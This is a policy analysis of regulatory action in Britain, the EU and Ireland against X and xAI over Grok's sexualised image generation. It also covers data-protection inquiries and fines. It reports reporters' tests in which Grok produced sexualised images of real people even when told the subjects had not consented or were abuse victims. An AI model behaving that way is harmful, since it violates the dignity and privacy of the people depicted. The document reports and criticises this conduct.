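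Wiggin's *Grok controversy* notes that the government also made this a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. Platforms have to manage the risk that people will use their service to commit priority offences, so X must now guard against the requests to Grok as well as the spread of the resulting images. The change came too late for most of Ofcom's case, because the surge of images was in January. It is also uncertain how many of those images are legally intimate. The definition includes images of people whose genitals, buttocks or breasts are covered only by underwear, but it is less clear whether it includes images of people in bikinis, which many users requested.

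The new offence punishes the person who types the request, which is where Musk's companies have said the blame belongs. Two other government plans deal with the makers of the tools. One would ban nudification tools. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, notes doubts about whether the ban would cover systems with many uses, such as Grok. Those doubts are reasonable, because a ban on products designed to undress people in images would catch the specialist sites but could easily miss a general chatbot that will do it on request.

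The other plan is to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised in a February speech that "no platform gets a free pass", City AM reported. Only legislation can change which services the Act covers, so the speech did not close the loophole, although City AM's headline said that Starmer "closes" it. In October, Ofcom's Grok investigation still covered only X.

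Ofcom has meanwhile been tightening what it expects of platforms. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) told technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes. Those measures apply to images already in circulation and do not cover a user who makes one privately in the Grok app.

### The Information Commissioner's case

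The ICO contacted X and xAI in early January and opened formal investigations of both on 3 February, the day Ofcom explained that it could not pursue the Grok app. The two regulators coordinate through a standing forum of British digital regulators. The ICO also signed a joint statement on AI images with 60 other privacy authorities.

Data protection law lets the ICO examine much more of Grok. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and a company that uses it must do so lawfully, fairly and transparently. Generating an undressed picture of someone can therefore break the law even if the picture never leaves one user's phone. The investigation also covers how xAI developed Grok. ICO staff will examine the companies' legal grounds for using the data, their technical design choices and the safeguards they built in (ICO, 2026).

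| | Ofcom | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies under investigation | X | X and xAI |
| Images that Grok posts on X | Covered | Covered if they show a real person |
| Images made privately in the Grok app | Not covered, except by age checks on pornography | Covered if they show a real person |
| Images of invented people | Covered if illegal and shared on X | Mostly not covered |
| Development of the model | Not covered | Covered |
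| Maximum fine | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Access blocking | By court order | No |

The ICO's most useful power may be the enforcement notice, which can order a company to change how it handles personal data or to stop handling it. The ICO could order xAI to put safeguards in the app, which Ofcom cannot do. In urgent cases, a notice can require compliance within as little as 24 hours. But the ICO must first be satisfied that the company is breaking the law, and in February it said it had not reached a view.

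*X marks the spot*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes the ICO's route as arguably the more straightforward because its legal questions are not new. That is fair as far as the law goes, but cases on familiar questions can still take years. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023, partly for its use of data on children under 13. TikTok appealed, and more than three years later the parties were still arguing over a preliminary issue, whether the ICO had the power to impose the fine.

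The Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO against TikTok in August 2026, according to Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026). TikTok had claimed protection under a provision of data protection law that restricts the ICO's power to fine companies over the use of data for special purposes such as journalism and art. X and xAI might well have tried a similar defence, since people use Grok to make pictures and some of those pictures are art, but the decision leaves them less room for it.

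In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise 11 large AI developers, including xAI. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that by October the other ten, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The ICO had paused its work with xAI because of the Grok investigation, so xAI's absence from the list is not evidence that it refused. But as a result, the developer under the most serious suspicion has made none of the promises that its competitors have.

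A court may rule on the app in a private claim before either regulator reaches a decision. Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned against AI pornography, alleges that Grok generated sexualised images and an abusive video of her. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that she wanted the court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into the chatbot. By late October she was also asking xAI to delete the images, according to *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (Tech Times UK, 2026). That article describes the case as a test of how British privacy law applies to AI systems. Asato doesn't have to show that anyone shared the pictures on X, so the gap in the Online Safety Act should not affect her claim. But a judge might grant an order that protects only her.

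### What changed in October

Ofcom narrowed the case in its update of 14 October. Investigators had found that users who had not proved they were adults could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. When Ofcom raised this with X, the company immediately changed its systems to block such material consistently for unverified accounts.

Ofcom then dropped its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, including the children's risk assessment and the related complaints procedures. It made no finding on whether X had broken those duties and kept the right to return to them. The case now covers only illegal content, including how X handles reports and complaints about it. Sexualised images of children stay within the case because CSAM is illegal content.

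Ofcom said that a narrower case would move faster, which is probably true. X's quick repair shows that a regulator can get the company to make a change without a fine when it can point to a specific fault. But the fault had little to do with Grok. Ofcom said it arose only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports that prompted the investigation. X escaped a finding on its duties to children by fixing a side issue, and Ofcom has yet to announce a finding on the images themselves.

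Some news coverage made the update look more damaging for X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) added that Grok was still generating sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom's account of the case contains no such finding. The News International credits the claim to Reuters, and it matches Reuters' own January test of Grok, described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The claim is therefore evidence of how Grok behaved shortly after X announced its restrictions, not in October.

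The test by nine reporters is strong evidence of how Grok behaved in January. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporter had told it that the subject was vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to Malwarebytes. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* adds that Grok edited photographs after being told that they showed victims of abuse. In the second round, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could be chance.

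Malwarebytes also notes that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts. This may be the most useful result for regulators, because Ofcom has to judge whether X's precautions were proportionate, and the ICO whether xAI built suitable safeguards into Grok. A company will struggle to argue that a safeguard is impractical when its main competitors already have it. In January, the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) had made a similar comparison with OpenAI's and Google's video generators. The Reuters experiment would help the ICO more than Ofcom, though, because any pictures that Grok gave the reporters in a private chat would fall outside the duties on illegal content.

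X has been more accommodating with Ofcom on other subjects. In May it agreed to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content faster and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. Ofcom (2026) said that meeting the targets would give UK users some of the strongest protections on the platform anywhere. X's first report, in October, showed that it had met its speed targets, although Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled such content. The Grok case has no equivalent published targets. X announced its January restrictions in its own words, and Ofcom has to judge whether they were enough.

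Ofcom's Grok investigation depends on the data it can demand. Meta, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's data demands in court and lost in late October 2026. The challenge alone doesn't make X uncooperative, and Ofcom has reported no penalty on X for a late or incomplete answer in the investigation. Since the judgment, X has one fewer argument for withholding the records that Ofcom needs, and Ofcom is still gathering evidence. In October Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update on Grok before the end of the year, but it had not done so by 2 December.

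## European Union: the Digital Services Act case against X

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, including X. It opened a formal case about Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened its own. By 3 December it had neither published findings on Grok nor ordered X to change it. The Commission had fined X €120 million in an older case, which is the best available guide to how long the Grok case could take.

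### Why the Commission is in charge

The DSA normally leaves a platform to the regulator of the EU country where it has its main office, which for X would be Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. But the Commission can designate a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as a "very large online platform", which brings extra duties that only the Commission can enforce. It designated X in April 2023. X reported 109 million monthly EU users a year later and about 95 million in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the full text of the decision in the older case.

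Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, national regulators can no longer enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches, according to the news site IT-Online. The Irish regulator helped prepare the Grok case and takes part in it, but the Commission decides it. This stops X from dealing with 27 regulators separately and settling with the mildest. If the Commission is slow, however, national regulators can act sooner only under other laws, such as data protection or criminal law.

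### X's risk reports

Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large platform to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from its service and "related systems". These are large-scale harms that can result from a platform's design or use, such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence or serious damage to mental health. The platform must also assess the risks before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and send the Commission a report. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did all of this when it built Grok into its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

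Unlike in Britain, outsiders can check part of this themselves, because platforms have to publish versions of their annual reports. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One of them described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on X as a "low risk item". On protecting children, the reports dealt mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform, which have little to do with adults making sexual images of children.

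X sent the first report in September 2023, about two weeks late. That report is easy to excuse because SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) dates Grok's arrival on X to 2024. The two later reports are harder to excuse because the Commission had raised the subject. In March 2024 it sent X an information request about the risks of spreading AI-generated content, and X replied that April. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reports that a further request, on 19 September 2025, concerned Grok, including antisemitic posts it had made that summer. Three months later xAI added one-click image editing.

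Whether X broke the law by leaving Grok out depends on whether Grok falls within the scope of the reports. Vergnolle cites the corporate and technical links between the two to argue that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system. X had to assess it in both cases. Her argument is persuasive for Grok on X, because Grok's account posts in X's threads and adds context to users' posts. In January X also announced a switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026), and the Commission extended its older investigation to cover the change. The argument is weaker for the standalone app, which people can use without visiting X.

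X does not appear to have explained the omission in public. Judging by its arguments in other disputes, its defence would probably be that a different company makes Grok. X Brasil argued this to the Brazilian authorities, and in the older DSA case X argued that the law binds only the company that actually provides the platform. But X told the Commission in May 2025 that its Dublin company would have "exclusive decision-making authority" over X in the EU. If so, the Dublin company decided to let Grok post there, and it had to assess the risks of that decision regardless of who built the chatbot.

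X could argue instead that the December change was too small to need its own assessment because Grok could already make images, but X's reports had not assessed the earlier image tools either. The change was also large in practice, because it let anyone alter a stranger's photograph in public with a short reply. A company that had considered the feature even briefly would probably have foreseen what people would ask for.

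Judging whether X met its duty to reduce risks will take more evidence. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. A team that small would be a weak safeguard, but X also has its own moderators, and the Commission has to judge X's precautions as a whole.

### The steps open to the Commission

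The table lists the Commission's main powers under the DSA and its public use of them over Grok.

| Step | DSA article | What the Commission can do | Grok case by 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 67 | Demand documents and answers | Sent in September 2025, before the scandal |
| Retention order | 72 | Make the company keep documents | Issued in January 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | 66 | Open a case and take over from national regulators | Opened 26 January 2026 |
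| Interviews and inspections | 68, 69 | Question people, search premises and demand explanations of algorithms | None announced |
| Interim measure | 70 | Order urgent changes before the case ends | None |
| Commitments | 71 | Make the company's own promises binding | None |
| Preliminary findings | 73, 79 | Tell the company which breaches it suspects and invite a reply | None |
| Decision and fine | 73, 74 | Find a breach, order an end to it and fine up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | None |
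| Periodic penalty | 76 | Charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of disobedience | None |
| Access blocking | 82 | Ask the Irish regulator to seek a temporary court order | None |

The Commission does not have to use every power or follow this order. It can ask for information through a simple request or a formal decision. It can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer to either, but for not answering only if it asked by formal decision. All six requests it sent X in the older case were simple ones.

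The retention order required X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. With the case still open in December, the Commission will have to extend the order if it wants the documents to remain protected. A retention order does not stop the images, but it can preserve evidence, such as messages about what staff knew before the launch, that would help show whether a breach was deliberate.

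Blocking is much harder to impose in the EU than it was in Indonesia. *Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*, a commentary on the DSA, describes it as a last resort, available only after the Commission has exhausted its other powers. A judge would then have to approve it.

If the Commission is allowed to count the 2025 revenue of the whole SpaceX group, the 6% limit on fines is about $1.1 billion and the maximum daily penalty is about $2.6 million. In the older case, the Commission took the position that the limit applies to each breach separately, so fines for several breaches could total more.

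### Why there was no interim measure

An interim measure was the only DSA order that could have forced a change to Grok within weeks. Article 70, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, sets the test. The Commission must have opened proceedings that could end in a decision against the platform, the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to the service's users, and there must be a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning one based on how the evidence looks at first sight. The order lasts for a fixed, renewable period, and a platform that disobeys it risks the same fines and daily penalties as for defying a final decision.

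Recital 142 in the DSA's preamble describes the power to order interim measures as a way to avoid developments that would be very hard to reverse with a final decision. Sexual images of real people fit this description well, because a fine two years later would not remove the copies strangers have already made.

When the Commission opened the case, it said it might impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", as quoted in Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. Press reports said it had none planned, and it has announced none since.

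There were good reasons for an order. The Commission could establish one suspected breach very quickly by checking whether X had sent it a report on the image tools before the launch. An order could also have been narrow, for example requiring X to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people in the EU, with little effect on other uses of X. Reuters' second round of tests, just after the case opened, showed that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures of real people.

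The Commission had made such a threat before. In April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that paid users in vouchers for watching, and said it intended to suspend the rewards. As with X, the main suspected breach was launching a risky feature without first assessing it. TikTok withdrew the scheme within days, before the Commission had issued any order. That August the Commission made binding TikTok's promise to keep the scheme out of the EU.

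The main argument against an order is timing. By 26 January X had announced its restrictions on Grok's account and the surge in public images had subsided, so the Commission would have had to show that the danger remaining on X was urgent. Much of the remaining danger was in the standalone app, which an order against X might not have reached. The quickest breach to prove was also the least useful basis for an order, because making X write a risk report would not have protected anyone that week. To justify limits on Grok itself, the Commission needed early evidence that X's safeguards were inadequate.

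An interim order also carried a legal risk. X was about to challenge its first DSA fine in court and would probably have challenged the order too. If judges had struck the order down, other platforms would have had less reason to fear the next one.

These are reasonable grounds for not ordering a shutdown of Grok's image tools in late January. They don't explain why the Commission failed to act in the first two weeks of the month, when an order would have done the most good. It could not issue an order then because it had not opened proceedings, but the DSA did not require it to wait until the 26th to open them. Ofcom and Malaysia's regulator had both acted by the 12th.

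The grounds are also a poor argument against a smaller order requiring X to keep its January restrictions in place across the EU. If the restrictions worked as X said, such an order would have placed almost no burden on the company. Without it, X's changes remained voluntary, and the company could weaken or drop them at any time.

### Two years to a fine

In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X on a broad set of suspicions. It split off three of them, which were easier to prove, and reached a decision on those in two years:

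- X sold "verified" blue ticks without properly checking who was behind the accounts.
- X's public archive of advertisements was slow, hard to search and incomplete.
- X denied researchers the access to public data that the DSA gives them.

The Commission issued preliminary findings on all three alleged breaches on 12 July 2024. X originally had until 9 August to reply, and two extensions moved the deadline to 26 September. More than 14 months later, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €45 million over its blue ticks, €35 million over its advertising archive and €40 million over researchers' access to data. By then the breaches had lasted at least 27 months.

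X did not comply at once, but by July 2026 it had relabelled its ticks from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). That month the Commission accepted X's plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access, giving X six months to carry it out. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had found the plan insufficient, partly because of weak audit arrangements. The Commission said it had responded by clarifying several points that X must take into account (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). If X keeps to the timetable, researchers will get the access in about January 2027 that the law promised them in August 2023.

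X contributed to the delay by asking for more time and disputing its access to the evidence, and the Commission had to answer those complaints or risk losing in court. But the three breaches were simple compared with the Grok case, since investigators could test a search tool themselves. The investigation into suspicions about illegal content, which is closest to the Grok case, moved more slowly. That part included the Commission's March 2024 questions about AI-generated content and was still unresolved in July 2026, more than two and a half years after proceedings opened.

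The Commission also held that the "provider" of X was the whole economic unit under Musk's control, and it made the Dublin company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk jointly liable for the fines. X.AI Holdings was then the parent of xAI, so the Commission has already treated X and Grok's developer as connected for the purposes of the DSA.

X had argued that only the turnover of its Dublin company should set the ceiling on its fines. When the Commission asked for the turnover of the whole group, X supplied only that of X Holdings. This meets the test of an uncooperative answer, because X could have provided the figures while disputing their relevance. The Commission imposed the fines without the group figures, since they were below the 6% ceiling even when it was calculated on X Holdings' turnover. It could not do the same for a fine of a billion dollars, though SpaceX's share sale has since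 made the group's revenue public.

The Commission also set a lower fine because the DSA was new and this was the first such decision. X could hardly rely on either reason in a decision about Grok.

### X's appeal and pressure from Washington

X, X.AI Holdings and Musk each filed a separate case against the fine at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. In a statement quoted by the security company Bitdefender, X blamed the fine on a superficial investigation, "grave procedural errors" and a "tortured interpretation" of the law. The Commission accepted X's plan despite the appeal. X must pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee while the court considers the case.

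X's complaint about access to the evidence has some substance. The Commission let X's outside advisers read the full evidence only in a room on its premises, for five working days. It later released 33 more documents, then refused nearly all the remaining requests for wider access. The Commission replies that the advisers used all five days and did not ask for more. The court may still find these limits too restrictive, and its ruling would affect how the Commission shares evidence in the Grok case.

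If the court accepted X's argument about the "provider", the effect on Grok would be greater. The maximum fine could then depend on the Dublin company's turnover. Similarly, Meta wants Ofcom to count only British revenue.

The US government has taken X's side. President Trump called the fine censorship, and within weeks the State Department announced sanctions on five people, among them Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. On 24 September 2026 the Justice Department said it had applied to support X's challenge in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the Commission of reaching companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". This accusation is hard to accept for X, which has a Dublin company and tens of millions of European users, but it has more force for the American parent companies and for Musk personally.

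The fine against X concerned misleading ticks, an advertising archive and data for researchers, and correcting these breaches did not require X to remove anyone's posts. ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), a statement by the legal group backing the appeal, calls the DSA a censorship law, but that charge fits this fine poorly. It could become stronger if the Commission used the DSA to limit the images Grok may generate, although sexual images of children are illegal in the United States too.

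Public evidence does not settle whether this pressure has affected the Commission. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was ready to defend the fine in court. It opened the Grok case less than two months after the fine, when the American objections were already clear, and has since continued to act against other American companies. But it has also accepted a plan from X that national regulators thought insufficient, and has neither imposed an interim measure nor issued findings in the Grok case. Political caution could explain these decisions, but so could ordinary legal caution.

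### Grok beside TikTok and Meta

The other DSA cases help to show whether ten months without findings is unusual.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: ticks, advertising archive, researchers | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 months |
| TikTok: addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | Almost 24 months |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | 31 months |
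| X: Grok | January 2026 | None by 3 December 2026 | More than 10 months so far |

The Grok case is not late compared with the two long cases, which concern the same kind of duty. On 6 February 2026 the Commission told TikTok that features such as infinite scroll could push users into "autopilot mode", and suggested that it redesign the app. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission issued further preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed tends to draw people into "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

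The Commission compares less well with its own handling of Meta. On 3 December it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta's four annual reports had identified that risk, so the Commission had to show that the analysis was too shallow. X's published reports contain no analysis of Grok. The Commission, which had promised to treat Grok as a priority, could therefore have issued findings on the missing assessment first and left the harder question of safeguards for later, just as it had split the older X case.

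X could end the case sooner by offering commitments, as Meta has done. On 30 November the Commission accepted Meta's promise to give Facebook and Instagram users in the EU more accessible ways to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). A comparable deal, which X has not publicly offered, might make the January restrictions binding, require outside testing and commit X to assess each new version of Grok before release.

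Vergnolle, writing as an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December, doubts that new rules will achieve much if the Commission doesn't enforce existing ones. She sees Grok as the easiest test, because hardly anyone disputes that CSAM is illegal. But that doesn't settle the case, because the Commission has to prove that X failed to foresee and limit the images. Its best evidence that X didn't foresee them is that X's own reports don't mention Grok. X owed another annual report in 2026, which can't plausibly leave Grok out.

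## Ireland: data protection and online safety action against X

X's European company is in Dublin, which gives Irish regulators an unusually large part in the dispute over Grok. The Data Protection Commission (DPC), which enforces the GDPR in Ireland, has opened two inquiries into Grok and has twice got X to stop using certain data to train it. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating X's age checks.

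### The lead authority and the ways around it

When a company handles personal data in several EU countries, Article 56 of the GDPR gives the lead to the data protection authority of the country where the company has its main establishment. For X, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), because X's Dublin company is responsible for the data of its European users. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. The final decision binds the company in all 27 EU countries and in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

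The law requires this coordination. X avoids 30 separate cases, and a woman in Portugal benefits from a decision made in Dublin but has to wait for it.

Another authority can handle a case that concerns only an office or people in its own country, unless the DPC takes the case over. This might cover a complaint about a picture of a Belgian woman, but probably not one about how Grok works everywhere.

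In exceptional circumstances, Article 66 lets an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people skip the normal procedure and immediately impose its own measures. These apply only on its own territory and last no more than three months. The authority must explain its reasons to the other authorities, the EDPB and the European Commission. If it thinks final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the EDPB for a binding decision, which the board must adopt within two weeks by a simple majority.

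The French authority, for example, could in principle have ordered X in January 2026 to stop people in France from editing strangers' photographs. But the order would have applied only in France, which is a serious weakness for this kind of harm. Someone in Belgium might still have edited a Frenchwoman's photograph and posted the result publicly.

The EU has also tried to deal with slow lead authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518*, adopted in November 2025, sets time limits for draft decisions, which the lead authority can extend only in exceptional, complex cases. If another authority responds to an extension by warning that people need protection, and the lead authority then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the situation is urgent enough for Article 66. The lead authority's decision remains valid even if it is late, so the main consequence of delay is that other authorities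 can more easily act without it.

These protections do not cover a company with no main establishment in the EU, which is why Italy could act on its own against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The standalone Grok app might be in the same position if xAI alone decides how the app uses people's photographs and has no main establishment in the EU.

### The urgent application of August 2024

On 7 May 2024, X began using its European users' public posts to train Grok. Users could object by making their accounts private or contacting X. X added a dedicated opt-out only in mid-July, and it did not reach everyone at once because of what X called a technical mistake. The DPC asked X to stop using the data or to delay the next version of Grok, expected in August. X refused, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns* (2024).

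The DPC then used section 134 of Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018* for the first time. The section lets the DPC ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of personal data when there is an urgent need to protect people, even if the DPC has not finished an inquiry. Normally the DPC must notify the company of the application, but if the matter cannot wait, it can ask for an interim order without the company present. Such an order lasts at most seven working days.

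The DPC first appeared before Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds on Tuesday 6 August, when she let it serve its papers on X at short notice. The main hearing followed on 8 August, the date the DPC gives for the proceedings in its statements.

X opposed the application and publicly called the order the DPC wanted "unwarranted, overbroad", as quoted in PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training*. In court it described the orders as "draconian" and said they could stop it from running the platform in Europe. That argument had some merit, because the DPC wanted to restrict the use of personal data to train any machine-learning system, and social networks commonly use such systems to rank and moderate posts.

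X also told the court that it had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. That could still be up to 10,000 posts in every billion, and the GDPR has no general exemption for small samples. Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI* (2024) reports that X, which had received the papers only two days before the hearing, wanted time to gather complex technical evidence. The DPC replied that there was nothing complex about what X had done with the data. It accepted that the safeguards X had introduced in July were adequate, but argued that X had already broken the law by then.

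The judge was unsympathetic to the technical mistake. She thought the better opt-out should have been available to all users from the start, and was concerned that X was still using the data it had collected earlier. X asked for an adjournment, which she would grant only if X first gave an undertaking, a formal promise to the court. X promised to stop using the data at 10.30 the next morning, according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*. On 4 September, X agreed to make the promise permanent and the court struck out the case.

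The result was quick, but narrower than many later accounts suggest. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes a promise about only the posts that X processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and mentions no deletion. X could therefore probably go on training Grok on later posts, as long as people could opt out. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* says instead that X had committed to permanently stop training on EU users' public posts. Pinsent Masons (2025) says much the same and adds that X deleted the data.

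The court also never decided whether the training had been lawful, so X could continue to say that it had always complied with the GDPR. On the day the case ended, the DPC announced that it had asked the EDPB for an opinion on the general question of using personal data in AI models (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The EDPB issued its opinion that December, giving the national authorities a shared view of the law but deciding nothing about X.

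### Two inquiries into Grok

On 11 April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The inquiry covers only the posts that X's Dublin company controlled, which are part of the material xAI used to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The Decoder suggested that xAI's purchase of X two weeks earlier might have prompted the inquiry. That is possible, because the purchase united the company holding the posts with the one that wanted to train on them, but the DPC did not give this reason. Another possible reason is that the 2024 case had left the main legal question open.

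The second inquiry concerns the sexualised images. The DPC said it had been in contact with X since the first press reports, and on 16 February 2026 it notified the company of a "large-scale inquiry". The Data Protection Commission (2026) lists four parts of the GDPR that X may have broken:

- Article 5, the basic principles for handling personal data, such as fairness
- Article 6, which requires a legal basis for each use of the data
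- Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into a product's design and default settings
- Article 35, which requires a written impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk

As in the Ofcom and European Commission cases, a missing assessment may be the easiest breach to prove. Article 25 addresses the harm more directly, because Grok edited strangers' photographs by default and the people in them had no chance to refuse.

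The inquiry covers images that Grok made and published on X. The inquiry may therefore do little for Europeans depicted in images that someone made privately in the Grok app, even if the DPC wins. The ICO's investigation is broader and includes xAI.

Neither inquiry appears to have reached a decision by early December 2026.

### The request over Grok Bot

In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information gathered by Grok Bot, X's AI agent. The problem was information about third parties. For instance, someone who connects an agent to their email may let it read messages from friends, patients or clients who do not know that the agent exists and so cannot opt out. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a POLITICO report that X had trained models on such material and confirmed that it had suspended this.

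The DPC was pressing other companies on the same subject. On 4 December it said that several had planned to train their models on data that agents had taken from people's private messages, but had committed not to after talks with the DPC. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) names no company, so it is unclear whether X gave the same commitment. If POLITICO is right, X had already trained on other people's information.

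It is unclear why X accepted the kind of request it had refused in 2024. The earlier court case may have made the DPC's threat more credible. X may also have seen little value in the data, or not wanted to be the only company to refuse. The suspension is weaker than the 2024 undertaking because X made no promise that a court could enforce. It also does not affect models X has already trained on the data.

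### X's age checks and the code it is contesting

Coimisiún na Meán is helping the European Commission with the DSA case over Grok, and it also enforces its own Online Safety Code for video-sharing platforms. The code is based on a different EU law, the audiovisual media directive, so the Commission's control of the DSA case does not prevent the Irish regulator from acting under the code.

On 8 September 2026 the regulator opened its first formal investigation of X under the code (Sherlock, 2026, *X being investigated as media regulator raises online safety code concerns*). X allows adult content and admits users under 16. The regulator suspects that X's age checks do not keep children away from such content, that its parental controls are ineffective and hard to find, and that X does not tell people about these controls when they sign up. The maximum fine is €20 million or 10% of relevant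 turnover, whichever is greater (Dina, 2026, *Irish regulator probes X over age checks*).

X had already challenged the code in the High Court, arguing that the regulator had exceeded its powers. The court dismissed the challenge on 29 July 2025, finding that the disputed part of the code fell within the directive and did not conflict with the DSA. In January 2026 the judge let X appeal on how the two laws fit together. The Irish Times' *X launches fresh court challenges against Coimisiún na Meán* (2026) reports that X then started further cases against the regulator, possibly over its decisions on complaints about the platform.

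X is entitled to bring these cases, but it has to obey the code in the meantime, and the regulator is now investigating whether it has. The investigation could end with a simple fix, as Ofcom's questions about X's age checks did. However it ends, it is unlikely to do much about Grok's images of adults.

### Why Irish fines take so long to collect

The DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026, but companies had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5% of the total, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

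The main reason is Irish procedure. A company has 28 days to appeal against a fine. Under the Data Protection Act, appeals over fines above €75,000 go to the High Court, which can confirm, change or annul the decision. The company does not have to pay while the appeal continues. If it does not appeal, the DPC must still ask the lower Circuit Court to confirm the fine, which the court does unless it sees a good reason not to.

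Twitter, as X was then called, took the shorter route. The DPC began an inquiry in January 2019 into Twitter's late report of a data breach and fined it €450,000 in 2020. The Dublin Circuit Court later confirmed the fine, according to Digital Watch's *Irish DPC confirms €450,000 fine against Twitter*. Companies with larger fines have much more reason to appeal. LinkedIn has appealed against its 2024 fines of €310 million. In a ruling on four preliminary issues, the High Court held that such an appeal covers only the fine, not the finding that LinkedIn broke the law, Irish Legal News reports.

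The maximum GDPR fine for a large company is 4% of its worldwide turnover, or about $750 million if the DPC could count the whole SpaceX group's 2025 revenue. But X could probably delay payment for years by appealing. An Irish fine is therefore a weaker short-term threat than the DSA fine, which X must pay or guarantee while it appeals.

A DPC decision can still matter while its fine is unpaid, because the courts may eventually uphold the fine and the decision can also order a company to change what it does. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order, but the company can ask for a suspension. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million for letting staff in China access Europeans' data and ordered it to stop the transfers, and TikTok obtained a suspension of that order. The inquiry had begun in September 2021, according to the High Court's judgment in *Tiktok Technology Limited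 & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025).

TikTok said obeying the orders would cost it billions of euros. In November 2025 the judge paused the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok tried to have the appeal heard by March 2026 and told its users about the DPC's decision. He found the evidence of TikTok's losses robust and the possible harm to users' rights "far from certain", as quoted in Irish Legal News' *High Court: Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*.

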